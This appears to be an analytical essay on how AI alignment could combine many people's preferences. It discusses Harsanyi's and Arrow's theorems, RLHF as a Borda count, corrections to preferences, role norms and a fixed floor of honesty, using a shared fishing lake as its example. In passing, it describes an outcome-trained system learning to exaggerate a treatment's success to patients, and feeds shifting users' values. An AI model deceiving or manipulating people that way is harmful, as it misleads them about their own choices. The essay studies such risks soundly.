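A common way to define what is good for a group is to add up what is good for its members. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out the best-known argument for this, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that every person and the AI system obey the standard axioms for maximising expected utility, that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Then the system's utility function must have the form

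U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

where x is an outcome, Uᵢ is person i's utility and wᵢ is a fixed weight. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, on the grounds that a fair judge should imagine being equally likely to turn out to be any of the people. At the lake, if utility equals earnings, light fishing by both gives a total of 6, heavy fishing by one gives 4, and heavy fishing by both gives 2.

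Adding Ana's and Ben's utilities requires a common scale, which their choices don't reveal. If a learner multiplies all of Ana's utilities by ten and divides her reliability, β, by ten, her predicted behaviour stays the same. But the highest total now comes from Ana fishing heavily and Ben fishing lightly, because 40 + 0 is more than 30 + 3. Any multiple above three has this effect.

A learner could make this error by accident. If Ana's β is four times Ben's and the learner assumes they are equal, it will infer that she cares four times as much as he does about the same sum of money. It would rank each person's options correctly but still get the collective interest wrong. The learner's model of human error therefore affects how much weight it gives each person, as well as what it thinks they want.

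Developers who use RLHF also combine people's preferences when they fit one reward model to many labellers' comparisons, often without choosing a rule for combining them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a proof that this amounts to a Borda count, in which an answer gets a point each time a labeller ranks another answer below it. Suppose three labellers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and two others rank them B, C, A. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins although three of the five labellers prefer A to B. If the developers had left out C, which nobody ranked first, A would have won by 3 to 2.

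The result also depends on which question labellers think they are answering. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a model that could write copyrighted stories. That is good evidence that they would enjoy it, but not that it would be good overall, since it would harm authors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest copyright holders might get a veto. For judgements about abusive language, developers might ask the people most likely to be its targets, who also tend to know more about its effects.

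### Who decides what counts as an error

If people's stated or revealed preferences contain mistakes, it seems better to correct them before adding them up, but then someone has to decide what the mistakes are. Edelman and colleagues argue that every method of correcting, or "laundering", preferences relies on judgements from outside those preferences, such as what counts as full information or which conditions make a choice unreliable.

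Suppose a town of 100 people is considering closing its high street to cars, and 55 oppose the plan. The designers of an AI planning system know that people tend to give losses too much weight. They estimate that 15 of the opponents would support the plan without this bias, so the system reports a corrected result of 60 to 40 in favour. Another team knows that people tend to underestimate how long building work will take. They estimate that 15 of the supporters would oppose the plan without this error, so their system reports 70 to 30 against.

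Both biases are real, but designers can't tell from the votes who has them. A shopkeeper who fears losing customers may be exaggerating the loss, or she may be right because she knows her trade. Designers are probably quicker to notice a bias that explains why people disagree with them. Without meaning to cheat, they could turn a disagreement about what the town is for into a finding that one side is irrational.

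A person whom an assistant wrongly corrects can often see what it has done and object, but the shopkeeper may never learn that a planning system counted her as a supporter, because only the total changes. The safest corrections are therefore those people make themselves. The town could tell everyone how similar closures had affected shops elsewhere, and then ask again. This would correct some false beliefs, but it would not address temptation or ideals that people fail to live up to. For those, the designers would at least need to apply the same correction to both sides and publish the uncorrected result.

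### Norms for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have each system follow norms for its role that the people it affects have agreed on, rather than preferences, corrected or not. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would meet a shared standard of good assistance. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, because labellers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they personally like it.

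They argue, partly on practical grounds, against a single system that maximises everyone's preferences. It would have to infer what billions of people want and plan production around it, which is computationally intractable. Its developers would also need to be impartial, although they depend on investors and governments that are not. Norms are less demanding because self-interested people can accept a rule that benefits each of them, and a machine only has to learn the rule. If all fishing assistants refused to help anyone exceed a quota, and Ana and Ben relied on them, each could earn 3 instead of 1 without the assistants needing to know why Ana oversleeps.

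However, an assistant would need a model of a person's shortfalls for other parts of its role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant sometimes puts a person's values ahead of an immediate request, and might dissuade an angry person from hurting someone. To do this, it has to recognise when a request doesn't reflect what the person values. The researchers accept this, and would build models of bounded human reasoning, including resource rationality, into assistants.

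Someone also has to judge whether people really agreed to the norms. Suppose Ana will accept a quota only if Ben gives her half of what he earns. She would get 4.5 and he would get 1.5, so both would still do better than without a quota. Ben might sign because he thinks the deal is fair, because he has misread it, or because he has a loan to repay on Friday. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour standards that can be justified to everyone involved on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. To apply that test to Ben's deal, we need to know what he understood and what else he could have done. We also need a view, which psychology can't supply, about how much bargaining power one person may use against another.

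Where people haven't reached an agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would sometimes use the norms people would agree on if they negotiated. A machine would then have to predict the outcome of a hypothetical negotiation, and someone would have to decide whether Ben keeps his impatience and false beliefs in it. If he does, his mistakes affect the norms, and if he doesn't, the designers are correcting preferences again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that when a system barely affects others, people can each run their own, so failing to agree matters little. That works for a system that chooses music, but not for one that manages a lake people share.

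The proposal therefore moves much of the modelling from the system to the process that sets its norms, and requires less of it. Nobody has to work out Ana's complete reward function to write a fishing quota. People can also read a quota and argue about it, which they can't easily do with the weights in a reward model.

Kazeev and Phan object that if the people negotiating hold harmful values, the process may endorse those values. For example, Ana and Ben might agree to keep newcomers off the lake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that the newcomers are affected too, so the agreement doesn't count without them. But this answer depends on someone deciding who is affected, and some of the people affected may not have been born yet.

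### Richer values and better institutions

Edelman and colleagues want to align institutions as well as AI systems with what people value, which they call full-stack alignment. They describe how a value can get lost between a person and a market. Someone joins a platform looking for meaningful connection. The platform measures daily active users, its advertisers count ad views, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Everyone may read their own figures correctly, but none measures connection.

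Their remedy starts with "thick" models of value, which record why someone values something and how it relates to their other values. A preference ranking can record that a person put their career before their relationships, but not whether they did so out of ambition or under pressure. A written principle such as "be helpful" is more informative, but doesn't settle whether an assistant should give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

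A thick model also limits what can count as a value. For example, designers might accept only things that a person considers part of living well, and exclude mere means such as getting rich. They might require a norm to come from something a community practises. Or they might let a new value replace an old one only if it corrects an error or omission in the old one. Edelman and colleagues compare these limits to a grammar, which restricts how people can form sentences but not what they can talk about.

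This still requires modelling shortfalls, because designers have to build a view of them into the format. The aim is to separate lasting values from passing preferences and addictions, but how long someone has wanted something is a poor guide to whether they value it, since a prejudice can last a lifetime and a wish to leave a violent partner may be only a week old. Asking what the person would endorse on reflection is better, but their answer may depend on how they reflect.

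The format can also change what people meant. Edelman and colleagues use the moral graph trial by Klingefjord and colleagues as their main example. Some participants began with answers such as "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". After the interview, they were considering questions such as whether the girl considering an abortion could consult trusted mentors. Edelman and colleagues see this as finding the value behind a slogan. But someone who believes that scripture settles the question could reasonably complain that the interviewer had replaced their view with one that secular people could share. Most participants felt well represented, so this probably wasn't a widespread complaint, but a minority could still have been dissatisfied.

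The more distinctive part of the proposal concerns institutions. In one example, an AI intermediary negotiates for thousands of consumers and pays companies according to how much they benefit their customers. Like the fine at the lake, this changes the companies' incentives. In the earlier model of a platform and its users, moreish and interesting content kept people on the platform equally long, so a platform paid by the item would earn the same from both, while one paid by benefit would earn seven times as much from the interesting content.

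The intermediary would still have to measure the benefit. If it used a survey, platforms would have a reason to influence the answers, just as they now have a reason to prolong visits. Edelman and colleagues list how to make measures resist manipulation as an open question, and describe thick models as still mostly theoretical. They are right that some failures lie in what institutions reward rather than in anyone's mind. But to reward the right thing, institutions must distinguish what benefits people from what merely holds their attention, which is the problem value learning started with.

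### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan think the problem is more basic, because people's values can be sincere and coherent but still disastrous. They argue that values and institutions sustain each other. Where officials are corrupt, it makes sense to distrust strangers and favour relatives, and these habits help keep the officials corrupt. An assistant aligned with local preferences would help people write more effective requests for favours.

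They would train every system to meet a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The system's objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, but it can't go below the floor to get better results. For example, it may draft a persuasive sales pitch, but it may not invent a customer's testimonial. If no acceptable answer exists, it refuses. Above the floor, it adapts to local customs and to legitimate disagreements, such as how to balance economic growth against conservation.

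Kazeev and Phan chose these four standards because developers can check each against something other than approval. They can score a system's forecasts, measure whether its advice worked, compare its stated confidence with its internal probabilities, and judge lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably and equally. Making honesty a constraint also prevents a kind of paternalism. A system trained only on outcomes could learn to exaggerate a treatment's chances of success, because confident patients are more likely to keep taking it.

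The floor isn't enough at the lake, because without a quota, accurate, honest and lawful assistants that serve their users well will tell Ana and Ben to fish heavily, and each will earn 1. If there is a quota, lawful assistants won't help anyone exceed it, and Ana and Ben can each earn 3. The floor can therefore help preserve a good institution such as the quota, but Ana and Ben have to create it first.

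An assistant can be accurate without modeling people much, since whether a vaccine works doesn't depend on what anyone values. But Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines how to measure competence, so an assistant still has to model the user to be competent. When a smoker asks where to buy cigarettes, for example, it has to work out whether the smoker's goal is to smoke or to quit. Kazeev and Phan also want systems to learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences, which is one of the corrections that value learning researchers have been trying to make.

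The floor may also be too low to prevent some of the harms that worry Kazeev and Phan. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. They don't want an AI to endorse such punishment, but parents can legally hit their children at home in over 130 jurisdictions. To be accurate, an assistant would have to report the evidence of harm. If a parent wanted obedience despite that evidence, the assistant would need another reason to refuse to help, such as a judgement that the child's interests also count.

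Critics might say that the floor reflects Western values. Kazeev and Phan concede that they defend it from within a tradition, but reply that its standards refer to facts outside any culture, and that almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate information and predictable rules. This is a good defence of accuracy but a weaker one of honesty, because a benchmark can test whether an assistant is honest but not whether honesty should always come before kindness or loyalty.

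### Whether humanity has a shared objective

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that humanity has no coherent objective for AI to align with. They point to wars, colonialism and environmental destruction, in which some groups gained while others lost. A system that raised productivity might enrich the wealthiest 0.01% and worsen poverty elsewhere, and whether this was good would depend on whose welfare one considered.

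They also cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method can always turn individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions, one of which is that no single person decides everything. For example, if three people rank three plans A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting then gives no consistent ranking, even if all three people have thought carefully and there is no error to correct.

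Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only rankings. Harsanyi's sum avoids it by also using how strongly people prefer things, but this requires a common scale across people. More importantly, people can share some interests even without a complete collective ranking. For example, Ana and Ben both prefer earning 3 to earning 1. Sornette and colleagues accept that people share an aim of survival and that life expectancy and productivity have risen, but say the shared aim doesn't settle trade-offs.

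A system could therefore pursue changes that benefit everyone and leave the rest to politics, though few changes benefit everyone. Coherent extrapolated volition would similarly act only where people's wishes agreed. If a shop by the lake sells more fuel and nets when people fish heavily, the quota hurts the shopkeeper, and someone must decide whether the shopkeeper deserves compensation. The sceptics are right that better knowledge of each person's values wouldn't settle this.

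Sornette and colleagues also warn that advanced AI could make old conflicts more dangerous. Societies have lived with incompatible goals partly because decisions were slow and failures often stayed local. If AI speeds up decisions and connects more of the economy, institutions will have less time to respond. This argument is based on historical patterns and the effect hasn't been measured, but it's a reason to improve institutions before the conflicts become urgent.

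### When AI changes the values it learns

A system may also change the values it is supposed to learn, which Großmann calls performative target shift. Suppose 30% of people say they want an assistant to make everyday decisions for them, and after two years with assistants that do this, 50% say so. By this measure, the assistants now match people's values better, although only the people have changed. They may have discovered that the help is useful, or lost confidence in their own judgement.

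A comparison group with a less directive assistant could show whether the assistant caused the change, but not whether the change was for the better. Developers could at least judge a system by people's values both before and after they used it, and investigate any large difference. Großmann concludes that human values don't provide a single fixed target, and that a fair process for choosing principles only moves the problem to defining a fair process. That is true, but the public can inspect and revise a process more easily than a system's guess about what everyone values.

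In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that feeds already influence the goals of whole societies. Humanity's goals emerge, without anyone setting them, as people argue, persuade and imitate one another, and recommender systems now filter many of the ideas that people encounter. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment with roughly 5,000 users of X, formerly Twitter. Switching from a chronological to an algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they switched back.

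The new attitudes may still be right and just as much the users' own, since newspapers and friends change people's minds too. But a machine that later learned a society's values from these users would partly learn the effects of a ranking system, and might then use what it had learned to rank more posts.

Chin and colleagues suggest ranking posts by whether they appeal to people across political divides, and using public input to decide what values AI systems should have. They also suggest slowing down recommendations when these are significantly shifting a user's ideology. The platform would then treat a rapid change of mind as a sign that something had gone wrong. It would slow the feed of someone who had just fallen for a conspiracy theory, and might also do so for someone who had just stopped believing in one.
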